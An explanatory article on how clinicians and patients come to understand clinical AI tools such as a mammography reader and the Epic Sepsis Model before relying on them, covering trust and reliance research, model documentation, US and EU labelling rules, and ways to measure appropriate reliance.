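# How clinicians and patients come to understand clinical AI systems before relying on them

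## Clinical AI systems, and what it means to understand one

A clinical AI system is software that learns from data and produces a finding, a risk estimate, a recommendation or an answer for use in patient care. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, monitor patients for deterioration, suggest drug doses and summarise records, and patients at home ask chatbots about their symptoms. In most of these uses, a person still decides what happens next, so whether the software helps depends on both the quality of its output and what that person does with it.

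*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, points out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has made the joint performance of human and AI one of its principles for transparency. To oversee a system, a user needs some idea of what it does, what it is good and bad at, and how it will behave with the next patient. This idea is the user's mental model of the system. It can be rough and untechnical, as long as it lets the user judge when to rely on the output and when to check it.

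### Four kinds of system

An AI image reader marks what looks abnormal in a scan, or sorts scans by how suspicious they are. Vara MG, a German product for breast screening, does both. In the German screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. Vara's viewer puts a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist beside examinations that the software rates as highly unsuspicious. It initially shows no tag or alert for the most suspicious ones. An alert appears only if the radiologist judges such an examination clear. It suggests a location on the image, and she accepts or rejects it.

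*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it. The comparison was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer. Some of the researchers work for Vara. A randomised Swedish trial, MASAI, had similar interim figures of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that the 2026 narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports as just short of statistical significance.

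A risk score reduces a patient's record to a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-record software company Epic, estimates the risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every 15 minutes, it gives each emergency and hospital patient a score from 0 to 100. Each health system picks a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert that prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The clinician then has to decide whether the patient needs antibiotics and fluids now, more tests, or nothing. Epic says that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

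Treatment recommenders go further and propose the action itself. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician, a research system that suggests doses for intensive care patients with sepsis. It assigns the patient's last four hours of data to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a simulated ward for the same dosing task and wrote the recommendations themselves. The physician assessed a mannequin and its charts, chose hourly doses, saw the suggested doses and then chose again.

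The newest kind is the assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text and can answer open-ended questions. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) presented two typical uses to a panel of staff, students and patients at Geneva University Hospitals: a public chatbot for questions about symptoms and care, and an internal tool that summarizes a patient's documents around a visit. Users of these assistants read fluent prose and decide what to do with it. A doctor decides whether to act on the summary or open the original letters, and a patient decides whether to wait, treat the problem at home or see someone. Users also shape the output by choosing what to ask, so an LLM assistant is harder to sum up in one error rate than an AI system that reads mammograms.

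Research covers these kinds unevenly. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions, and 11 the administrative and documentation work in which software drafts text for a person to approve.

### Three things a user could understand

One kind of understanding is knowing how the system computes its output. The second version of the sepsis model is an ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Almost nobody on a ward needs to know this. The 2026 review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* concludes that clinicians can use a model safely without detailed knowledge of how developers build it. According to the review, they do need to know whether a stated risk matches the actual frequency of sepsis, what trade-offs a threshold involves, and how many false alarms to expect.

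The exceptions tend to be facts about inputs. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. This is worth teaching because it helps clinicians predict how the score will behave and see that a high score may partly reflect a colleague's existing suspicion of infection.

A user could also understand how the system behaves across different kinds of case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area during which the second version ran without staff seeing its scores. At a threshold of 25, it caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. False alarms were also far more common among older patients. The model flagged about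 a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. So if a doctor already suspects sepsis in a 25-year-old, the absence of an alert gives little reassurance (though only 54 of the study's sepsis cases were in the younger group), and an alert for an 80-year-old is a weak signal. The score is not a probability, so 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Its meaning also varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a doctor who moved from one to the other would misread the score if she kept her old sense of what counts as high.

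Understanding a clinical AI system also includes knowing how its advice affects the user's own decisions, which is easier to overlook because it concerns the user as much as the software. In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert. Tagged examinations are presumably easier, and the researchers had no way to time readings without AI, so the tag's own contribution is unknown. The published counts allow a rough check on whether the tag leads radiologists to miss cancers. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (about 13 per 100,000) when at least one of them used the viewer, and 25 in 107,164 (about 23 per 100,000) when neither did. These counts are too small to conclude that the tag made anyone miss a cancer, especially since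 they are unadjusted and radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations on to a consensus meeting. But a radiologist has to know that she speeds up after seeing "normal" before she can ask whether it affects what she finds.

A system's behaviour and its influence on the clinician arguably matter more than its computation because of the decision she has to make. She has one output for one patient, and must accept or override it. Knowing how the system behaves and how it influences her helps her judge whether it is likely to be right in this sort of case, and whether her agreement with it is independent. In Vara's viewer, for example, the alert appears after the radiologist has formed a view, but the "normal" tag is there before she has looked at the images, so the tag can influence her initial view.

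### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary predates clinical AI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which first dealt with autopilots, ships and paper mills. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways in which automation goes wrong around people. Misuse is relying on automation too much and so failing to monitor it properly. Disuse is neglecting it, which they attributed most often to false alarms. Abuse is designers and managers automating a task without regard for how that affects the people left operating it.

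Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who forget how rare the condition is. In the Boston data, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, or 33 in every 1,000. The model flagged about 20 of those 33, along with about 120 (12%) of the other 967. Clinicians would have faced six false alerts for each true one, and some would reasonably have stopped checking the alerts, even though the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients well by the usual statistical measure.

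*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, and most later work rests on that distinction. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the system. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. Operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the machine tend to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to leave the machine running. A questionnaire about trust can therefore poorly predict what someone will do on a busy night.

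Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also want it to be specific, attached to particular functions and situations rather than to the product as a whole. If a clinician trusts the sepsis score equally at 25 and at 80, her trust has low specificity, even if its average level is about right. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust", which may be unwelcome advice to a vendor or a hospital keen on adoption.

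Clinical researchers now mostly state the goal in terms of behaviour. Bjelogrlic and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Another is lack of knowledge, since a junior doctor can check the advice carefully and still not know enough to spot the error.

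### Why a good system and a good clinician can make a poor pair

Take some invented numbers. A clinician working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and a system gets 85. Both are right in 68 cases, only the system in 17, only the clinician in 12, and neither in 3. If the clinician always picked the better answer, the pair would get 97. If she always deferred it would get 85. Now suppose that she accepts the system's correction in only 4 of the 17 cases where she needs it, and gives way in 9 of the 12 where she was right to begin with. The pair gets 75, worse than either alone, and neither the system nor her medical knowledge has changed. (Researchers score the two kinds of disagreement separately, as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

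Results from actual studies are mostly better than this. Strong and colleagues count 121 of their 140 studies as positive on the outcome each study had chosen, but they warn against reading that as an estimate of effectiveness, since many studies took place in controlled settings and few followed patients' outcomes. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, where a clinician and AI together outperform either alone, was uncommon.

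Only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust. Researchers asked people about their trust in 41 of these, observed behaviour in 17, and checked whether trust or reliance tracked the system's correctness in 6 (some studies did more than one). Strong and colleagues count ten of the 57 studies as describing over-reliance, automation bias or confirmation bias, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. They group these problems with under-reliance, such as dismissed alerts, and with collapses of trust after clinicians saw the system err, even when its performance stayed within the expected range. They do not count these separately, and it is unclear from their wording whether the ten includes them. Ten of 57 is a poor guide to how common over-reliance is, because researchers cannot detect it just by asking people how much they trust a system.

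Older experiments suggest why these failures happen to competent people. Lee and See describe studies in which people who had several tasks besides watching a highly reliable automated system missed its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices. A clinician on a ward round is more like the people with several tasks. Lee and See also report that a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one, and that people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. That is probably the best argument from this older work for telling clinicians where a system fails before they encounter the failure themselves.

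Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that novices tend to over-rely on AI, because they are worse at detecting errors, and that experts may under-rely on it. Warning a whole department about over-reliance could therefore easily lead its consultants to rely on AI too little.

### Clinicians and patients

A clinician is trained in the disease and can usually get other evidence by examining the patient, repeating a test or asking a colleague. She also remains responsible for the decision, according to thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed, although two others observe that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence it.

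Bjelogrlic and colleagues note that patients bear the consequences when their clinicians rely on AI systems, and most will not see the output or know what the clinician made of it. Patients and family carers are also starting to use symptom chatbots and similar tools directly. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has no examination findings and often no medical training to check the answer against, and there may be nobody else who could notice if it is wrong.

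## Deciding what users need to know and writing it down

Before a hospital can teach users about a clinical AI system, someone has to decide which facts they need and write them down. Developers know most of these facts, but clinicians know what decisions they will be used for. Researchers have mostly studied this problem by interviewing developers, clinicians or both, and in one case by bringing the two groups together with patients and lawyers.

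### What pathologists asked for

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by examining slices of tissue, and they can disagree about the grade. Beyond an explanation of each prediction, those in the study wanted to know at the outset what the system was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what medical standards it reflected. They compared this to getting to know a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

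Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, later sorted the requests under four heads:

- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the system does overall, and how well it does on the kinds of tissue that people find hard.
- **Functionality:** what information it uses, for instance whether it has the patient's history.
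- **Medical point of view:** who supplied the grades it learned from, and whether it grades severity conservatively or liberally.
- **Design objective:** whether its designers meant it to work alone or with a person, and whether they cared more about missed cancers or false alarms.

It is useful for a pathologist to know how strictly a piece of software grades. If she knows that a colleague tends to grade high, she can allow for it when they disagree, and she can do the same with software if someone tells her whether it tends to grade high or low. She can't learn this from an overall accuracy figure, because two systems that are both right 80% of the time can err in opposite directions.

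When Cai and colleagues tried to supply this information for the prostate system, they found they didn't have all of it. The pathologists wanted to know how the system handled crushed tissue and other difficult cases. The images had no labels for these cases because the developers had collected only grades, which were what the system was meant to predict. The team put off the extra labelling because of the cost, and went ahead later mainly because the system had stopped improving and the developers wanted to find its errors.

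The engineers knew other facts that no one had written down. For example, the system sometimes split a single gland in two and marked one half as cancerous, a mistake no pathologist would make. Different engineers knew about different oddities of this kind.

A developer's answer can also be true but of little use. When the team asked an engineer on another project what inputs a model used, the engineer answered "images and metadata". The team then asked what information a doctor would normally consider but the model does not receive, and what the model receives but the doctor cannot see. This time the engineer gave specifics, such as the model's lack of training on how disease progresses over time.

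The requests also changed the prostate system. Pathologists minded missed tumours much more than false alarms, since they could check a false alarm but might never look again at a patch the system had not flagged. The developers retuned the system to miss fewer tumours. This is a good reason to draft the user document early, while the developers can still change the software.

### Where clinicians and developers differ

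*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) reports interviews with eight hospital clinicians in the Netherlands and eight people who develop or implement medical AI. Both groups thought that clinicians must be able to judge whether a patient resembles those the system was trained on. Clinicians asked where the data came from, how many patients they covered and which patients the developers had left out. One asked whether a model trained on patients with one stage of lymph node spread would still work for a patient at the next stage.

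The AI experts and some clinicians disagreed about what should happen when a patient falls outside the system's intended scope. The experts thought it safest for the software to restrict the inputs or block the prediction. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether to use the system. One pointed out that some people of 72 are in better shape than their age suggests, while some in their sixties function like people of 80. This is a fair point, but if developers tested a model only on people under 70, nobody knows how it performs at 72, however fit the patient is. Experts also suggested pop-up warnings, but clinicians were divided about them because they already see so many that they might dismiss another without reading it.

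The two groups also wanted different information about performance. Experts wanted to give clinicians an uncertainty band to help them recognise unusual cases. Clinicians wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment decision on. One clinician could work out what each measure meant but still couldn't tell whether the value was good. The experts can't easily answer this, because "good enough" depends on the clinical question of what happens to the patient after a wrong result.

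Experts and clinicians each had gaps that the other group could fill. Experts brought up class imbalance (how unevenly the training cases split between groups, such as patients with and without the disease) before they had seen any example documents. Clinicians called it very important, but only after the researchers showed them a document that mentioned it. The experts admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to write the section on limitations, because they can't tell which limitations are dangerous. So a hospital will probably get an incomplete list if it only asks its clinicians what they want to know, or if it leaves the drafting to the vendor.

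The sample was small and probably enthusiastic. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, and eight took part. All eight were from academic or specialised hospitals, and many described themselves as intrigued by AI. Busier or more sceptical clinicians might want a shorter document, or none.

### Agreeing on priorities

Interviews tend to produce long lists of wishes. At Geneva University Hospitals, Bjelogrlic and colleagues tried a method that requires participants to rank their wishes. They chose 31 people from 44 applicants, of whom 11 were health professionals and the rest included patients, carers, students, software developers and administrators. Between 20 and 29 people attended each of the six workshops, which lasted about an hour each.

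In the first workshop, participants wrote down what they liked, disliked and wanted to know about AI, without a framework to guide them. In the second, they sorted 26 candidate requirements, drawn from existing standards and law, into essential, useful and accessory. In the third, they considered five scenarios, from a public chatbot to a treatment recommender, and rated from 1 to 10 how much transparency they would need before accepting each. They repeated these ratings in the fourth after a technical briefing of up to 20 minutes. Lawyers answered their questions in the fifth, and in the sixth they voted on concrete proposals.

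The top requirement was the ability to request human review of an automated decision, which 84% of participants called essential. The next three, each called essential by 68%, were an explanation of the factors behind an output, documentation of the training data, and a statement of the system's confidence. Only 4% considered environmental impact essential. The level of transparency they required rose from about 6.5 for the public information tool to more than 7.7 for treatment, and the briefing had no detectable effect on it.

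The final workshop may be the most useful part for a hospital, because people often agree with a principle but dislike what it involves. In 151 evaluations of proposed solutions, the groups accepted the solution as it stood 79 times, wanted more discussion 44 times, sent it back for rework 26 times and rejected it twice. One rejected proposal would have recorded the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan. Support for a right to human contact weakened in the highest-stakes scenarios, where participants doubted that the hospital could provide it.

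The top-ranked requirement, human review, differs in kind from what the pathologists wanted because a document can't provide it, although it can name the person to call. The difference probably reflects who was asked, since most of the Geneva panel would be affected by a decision, while the pathologists were making one. The panel was also self-selected and came from a single hospital, and its ratings are stated preferences. The researchers have not yet tested whether meeting those preferences leads anyone to rely on a system more appropriately.

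### Model cards, labels and instructions for use

A model card is a one- or two-page summary of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. Google researchers devised the format, mainly for communication among developers. Sendak and colleagues adapted it for clinicians as "Model Facts", borrowing from the drug fact boxes that summarise a medicine's benefits and risks. The label includes guidance on when to use a model's output and when not to. Manufacturers supply medical devices with a manual called the instructions for use. Researchers who publish a prediction model often follow TRIPOD-AI, a reporting checklist for journal articles.

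Mingels and colleagues filled in a model card, a Model Facts label and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for the same model and showed all three to each of the 16 participants. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least. But the Model Facts example lacked the number of patients in the training data, the criteria for including them and the class imbalance, all of which participants found in the TRIPOD-AI version. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, and each document had a different layout, so the preferences may be partly due to order and layout.

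No single format covered everything the participants wanted. The table combines their requests from the two interview projects with the problems that they and the researchers described.

| Field | What it should contain | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision, the patients and the stage of care that the output is for | Users apply the tool at a different stage of care |
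| Uses to avoid | Named groups and situations, such as pregnancy | Developers write it too vaguely |
| Training data | Origin, number of patients, exclusions, share with the condition | The Model Facts example omitted most of this |
| Source of the "right" answers | Who labelled the cases, and their qualifications | Users assume a different standard of expertise |
| Inputs | What the system uses, and what a clinician would consider that it lacks | Engineers answer too generally |
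| Performance | Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, and results for difficult kinds of case | Developers give one overall figure, or never labelled the difficult cases |
| Typical errors | Which way the system leans, with examples of strange mistakes | The knowledge is scattered among engineers |

A mistake in the first row can affect treatment. Mingels and colleagues describe INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, it was used to guide the choice of first treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. The tool had no basis for estimates about patients at that stage, although nothing was wrong with the software itself.

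A large number in the training-data row can also make a model seem better than it is. One clinician wanted to know the number of patients to estimate how good the model was. More data tend to help, but a model trained on 100,000 people from elsewhere may do worse on local patients than one trained on 5,000 people who resemble them, so the number means little unless the label also describes who the patients were.

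### Why the figures have to be local

Performance is the hardest field to fill in for all users at once, because what a positive result means depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

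In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, the system flags 180 of the 200 people in every 1,000 who have it. It also flags 80 of the 800 who do not, so 180 of the 260 positive results are correct, or about 69%. In a screening programme where 1% have the condition, the system flags 9 of the 10 people in every 1,000 who have it and 99 of the 990 who do not. Only 9 of those 108 positive results are correct, or about 8%. A doctor who learned at the clinic that a flag usually means disease would be wrong about 11 of every 12 flagged people if she assumed the same in the screening programme.

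The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value, and the general formula for it is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The odds therefore go from 1:4 to 9:4 in the clinic and from 1:99 to 9:99 in the screening programme. Negative results, unlike positive ones, are more reliable in the screening programme, where about 0.1% are wrong, compared with about 2.7% in the clinic.

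Developers often lead with a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. In the example, the AUC would be the same in the clinic and the screening programme, even though a flag means very different things in the two places. The AUC also doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. A clinician told Mingels and colleagues that a model with an AUC of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Both groups thought clinicians would be more familiar with counts of false positives and false negatives.

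A label is safer if its figures come from the hospital's own patients, at the threshold the hospital has chosen. A hospital could instead put its own prevalence into the formula with the developer's sensitivity and specificity, and print the result. This is much better than nothing, but those two figures often change from one hospital to another. The sepsis model described earlier caught a much smaller share of cases in young patients than in old ones, so a hospital with younger patients would see lower sensitivity from the same software. The threshold at which it caught 60% of cases also differed widely between hospitals.

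Estimating those figures precisely takes many patients when the condition is rare. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 patients include only about ten with the condition. If the system catches nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 10,000 patients and 90 of 100 cases caught, the margin of error shrinks to about six percentage points either way. Small hospitals may have to pool their data or use data from similar hospitals, and this should then be stated on the label.

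### Whether clinicians use what developers write

Clinicians in the Dutch interviews said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read much about a model. They expected users to skip disclaimers or forget them. They favoured a short summary inside the software, with the detail a click away, plus workshops and practice sessions.

People may also read a label without understanding it. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label, including its table of performance and validation results. That label was written for clinicians, so shortening a technical document is evidently not enough to make it understandable.

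Cai and colleagues similarly found that pathologists couldn't use performance metrics to decide how to work with the system, partly because they didn't know their own accuracy on each kind of case and so had nothing to compare the system with. The team therefore added advice to its introductory materials. It explained that the system was better than general pathologists at telling the lowest grade of prostate cancer from the next one up. It advised pathologists who were torn between the two grades to consider the system's suggestion carefully if the system suggested the lower one, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too high.

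Twenty pathologists then used the materials in an eight-week study, and 17 of them answered questions afterwards. Everyone had received a weekly reminder, but only nine of the 17 mentioned the advice when the researchers asked what they remembered. With the system's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, and the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without the system, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance.

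The similar unaided scores make it less likely that the first group were just better pathologists. But the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and pathologists who found the advice useful may have remembered it for that reason. A fair test would give the advice to a random half of the users, as some later tutorials built on this work could do. For now, the result is a reason to put at least one concrete instruction beside the statistics on a label.

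### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, the most detailed duty to inform users is about to end. It is part of the certification programme for health-record software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical essay on the change. These include the tool's developer and funder, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Most of the fields in the table above correspond to one of these attributes.

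In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, it removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having record software certified under ONC's programme.

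Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. For the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports of low engagement among clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Low engagement fits what the Dutch clinicians predicted, though the developers who reported it also bore the cost of the requirement. The old rule let developers meet the requirement with a link to another page, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), and busy clinicians may not follow links.

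The hospital staff who choose a system and work out local figures also need to know its training population and tested performance, so low readership on the wards is a weak argument for withholding that information from hospitals. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule. For now, a hospital that wants these facts should require them in its contract with the vendor.

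Software that counts as a medical device must also follow the Food and Drug Administration's labelling rules. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that labelling for AI-enabled devices describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations, and suggested a model card as one way to do this. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, and some predictive tools in health-record software are not medical devices.

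The European Union is moving the other way, but slowly. Article 13 of its AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, foreseeable risks, the input data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. (The Act treats staff's general AI literacy separately.)

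The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to provide instructions for use. Article 13 of the AI Act does not require providers to calculate the predictive value at each hospital, so hospitals will usually have to do this themselves.

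## Measuring whether users rely on the system appropriately

Even when a label is well written, a hospital needs to test whether anyone understands it. It should write the test before planning the teaching, because trainers otherwise tend to test whatever they taught. For example, if a vendor demonstrates the product and the test is a questionnaire about confidence in it, a good demonstrator will get excellent results whether or not anyone can spot a bad recommendation.

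Writing the test before the course makes the course designers decide what users should be able to do afterwards. If the test for the sepsis model includes a feverish 25-year-old for whom the model raised no alert, the course has to cover the model's weakness in young patients. Users should also take a version of the test before the course, because a good score afterwards may only reflect what they already knew. Each version needs new cases, because users could otherwise pass by remembering the earlier ones.

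A team that collects five independent measures and picks one afterwards also has about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed.

### Asking users what they know

The simplest test is to ask users about the facts on the label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such questions for things that testers can't observe. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2016) gives the example of a device that users must not operate in an oxygen-rich room. Testers would struggle to stage that situation convincingly, so they ask about it. FDA wants these questions to be open-ended and neutrally worded.

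For the sepsis model, a tester could ask what a score of 30 means, which patients the model misses most often, and what fraction of flagged patients have sepsis (about one in seven). Questions with numerical answers let the tester see how far off people are. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) had lay participants judge whether cases were a cold, influenza or dengue, and asked them to estimate positive predictive values before and after the AI's advice. Asking people how well they understand the system is much less useful, since the answer mostly measures their confidence.

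People can know a fact and not use it. A doctor may write in a quiz that the score is not a probability and still read 70 as "probably sepsis" during a night shift. People also forget what they learned in training. The FDA advises manufacturers to wait between training users and testing them, for an hour in some cases and for a day or more where forgetting could be dangerous. Even a wait of that length may be too short for a hospital, where a nurse might not see a relevant case for months.

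A harder test is to show users a new patient and ask what the system will output. This can reveal a mental model that works well even if the user can't put it into words. Scores should be compared with a sensible baseline, though. The sepsis model flagged about 140 of every 1,000 stays, so a user who always predicted "no alert" would be right about 86% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Testers can avoid this problem by including roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients.

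Asking users to predict whether the output will be right is also useful. A doctor may correctly expect an alert for an 80-year-old without realising that it will probably be false, which she needs to know to decide what to do. Nobody can predict an LLM assistant's exact wording, so the question has to be narrower, such as whether its summary of five letters will mention that the patient stopped taking a blood thinner.

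Prediction tests don't reproduce the pressure of a real decision. Someone who can predict the system's errors when asked may not look for them during a busy shift.

### Trust scores beside accept-or-reject decisions

Researchers probably use trust questionnaires so much because they are cheap and quick. People usually rate their agreement with a few statements, such as "I believe in the system", and researchers average the ratings. They then check the scale's internal consistency, meaning whether people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. A scale can easily pass this check and still predict people's behavior poorly.

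A trust score of six out of seven is too high for a bad system and may be too low for a good one, so researchers can't tell from the score alone whether users rely on the system appropriately. They learn more by asking users about individual recommendations, some right and some wrong, and recording what they do with each.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online pilot that measured appropriate reliance among 68 health professionals (59 nurses and nine physicians). Each participant read 21 vignettes (short written patient cases), each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much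 they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. Afterwards they learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost ten points.

Before getting any feedback on a case, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, after statistical adjustment. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), and they rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). Overall, 66% of their decisions were correct, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation.

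Fifty of the decisions counted as rejections were actually missing answers from a group with a 45-second limit. With these excluded, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones, so the main result doesn't depend on counting missing answers as rejections.

An average difference in trust is consistent with this behaviour. Someone who accepts any recommendation she rates above 3 for trust will still accept it if her rating drops from 5 to 4. However, Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether individuals accepted recommendations that they themselves distrusted. Participants also rated their trust after the accept-or-reject question, on the same screen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their decisions. That would tend to make trust and behaviour look more closely related than they are.

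The 50% figure is not an estimate of what happens on a ward, because the system was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept. The researchers drafted the cases with an LLM, using a 2010 textbook, and one physician reviewed them. Most participants were nurses, who don't usually make these diagnoses alone.

The study also did not record what participants thought before they saw the recommendation. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have given up a right answer, which is over-reliance on the AI, or she may have been about to make the same mistake herself, which is mostly a lack of medical knowledge. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, raises the same objection to measuring reliance by counting how often people follow right advice and ignore wrong advice.

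### Scoring changes of mind

The usual solution is to ask for an answer, show the AI's advice and ask again. In the intensive-care simulation mentioned earlier, physicians chose their doses in this way. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores for such experiments in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions case by case:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right

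relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a clinician and an AI system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the clinician is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The clinician alone would score 70% and the AI alone 80%.

One clinician thinks about each disagreement with the AI. She adopts its answer in 14 of the 20 cases where only the AI is initially right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 10 where only she is. Adding the 60 cases where both are initially right, she ends with 80 right answers. A second clinician copies the AI every time and also ends with 80, while a third ignores it and stays at 70. The table compares the three clinicians on these scores and on several others defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

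| Measure | Selective user | Copier | Ignorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy where user and AI first disagreed | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 88% | 100% | 70% |
| Disagreements where the user switched | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| RAIR | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| RSR | 60% | 0% | 100% |

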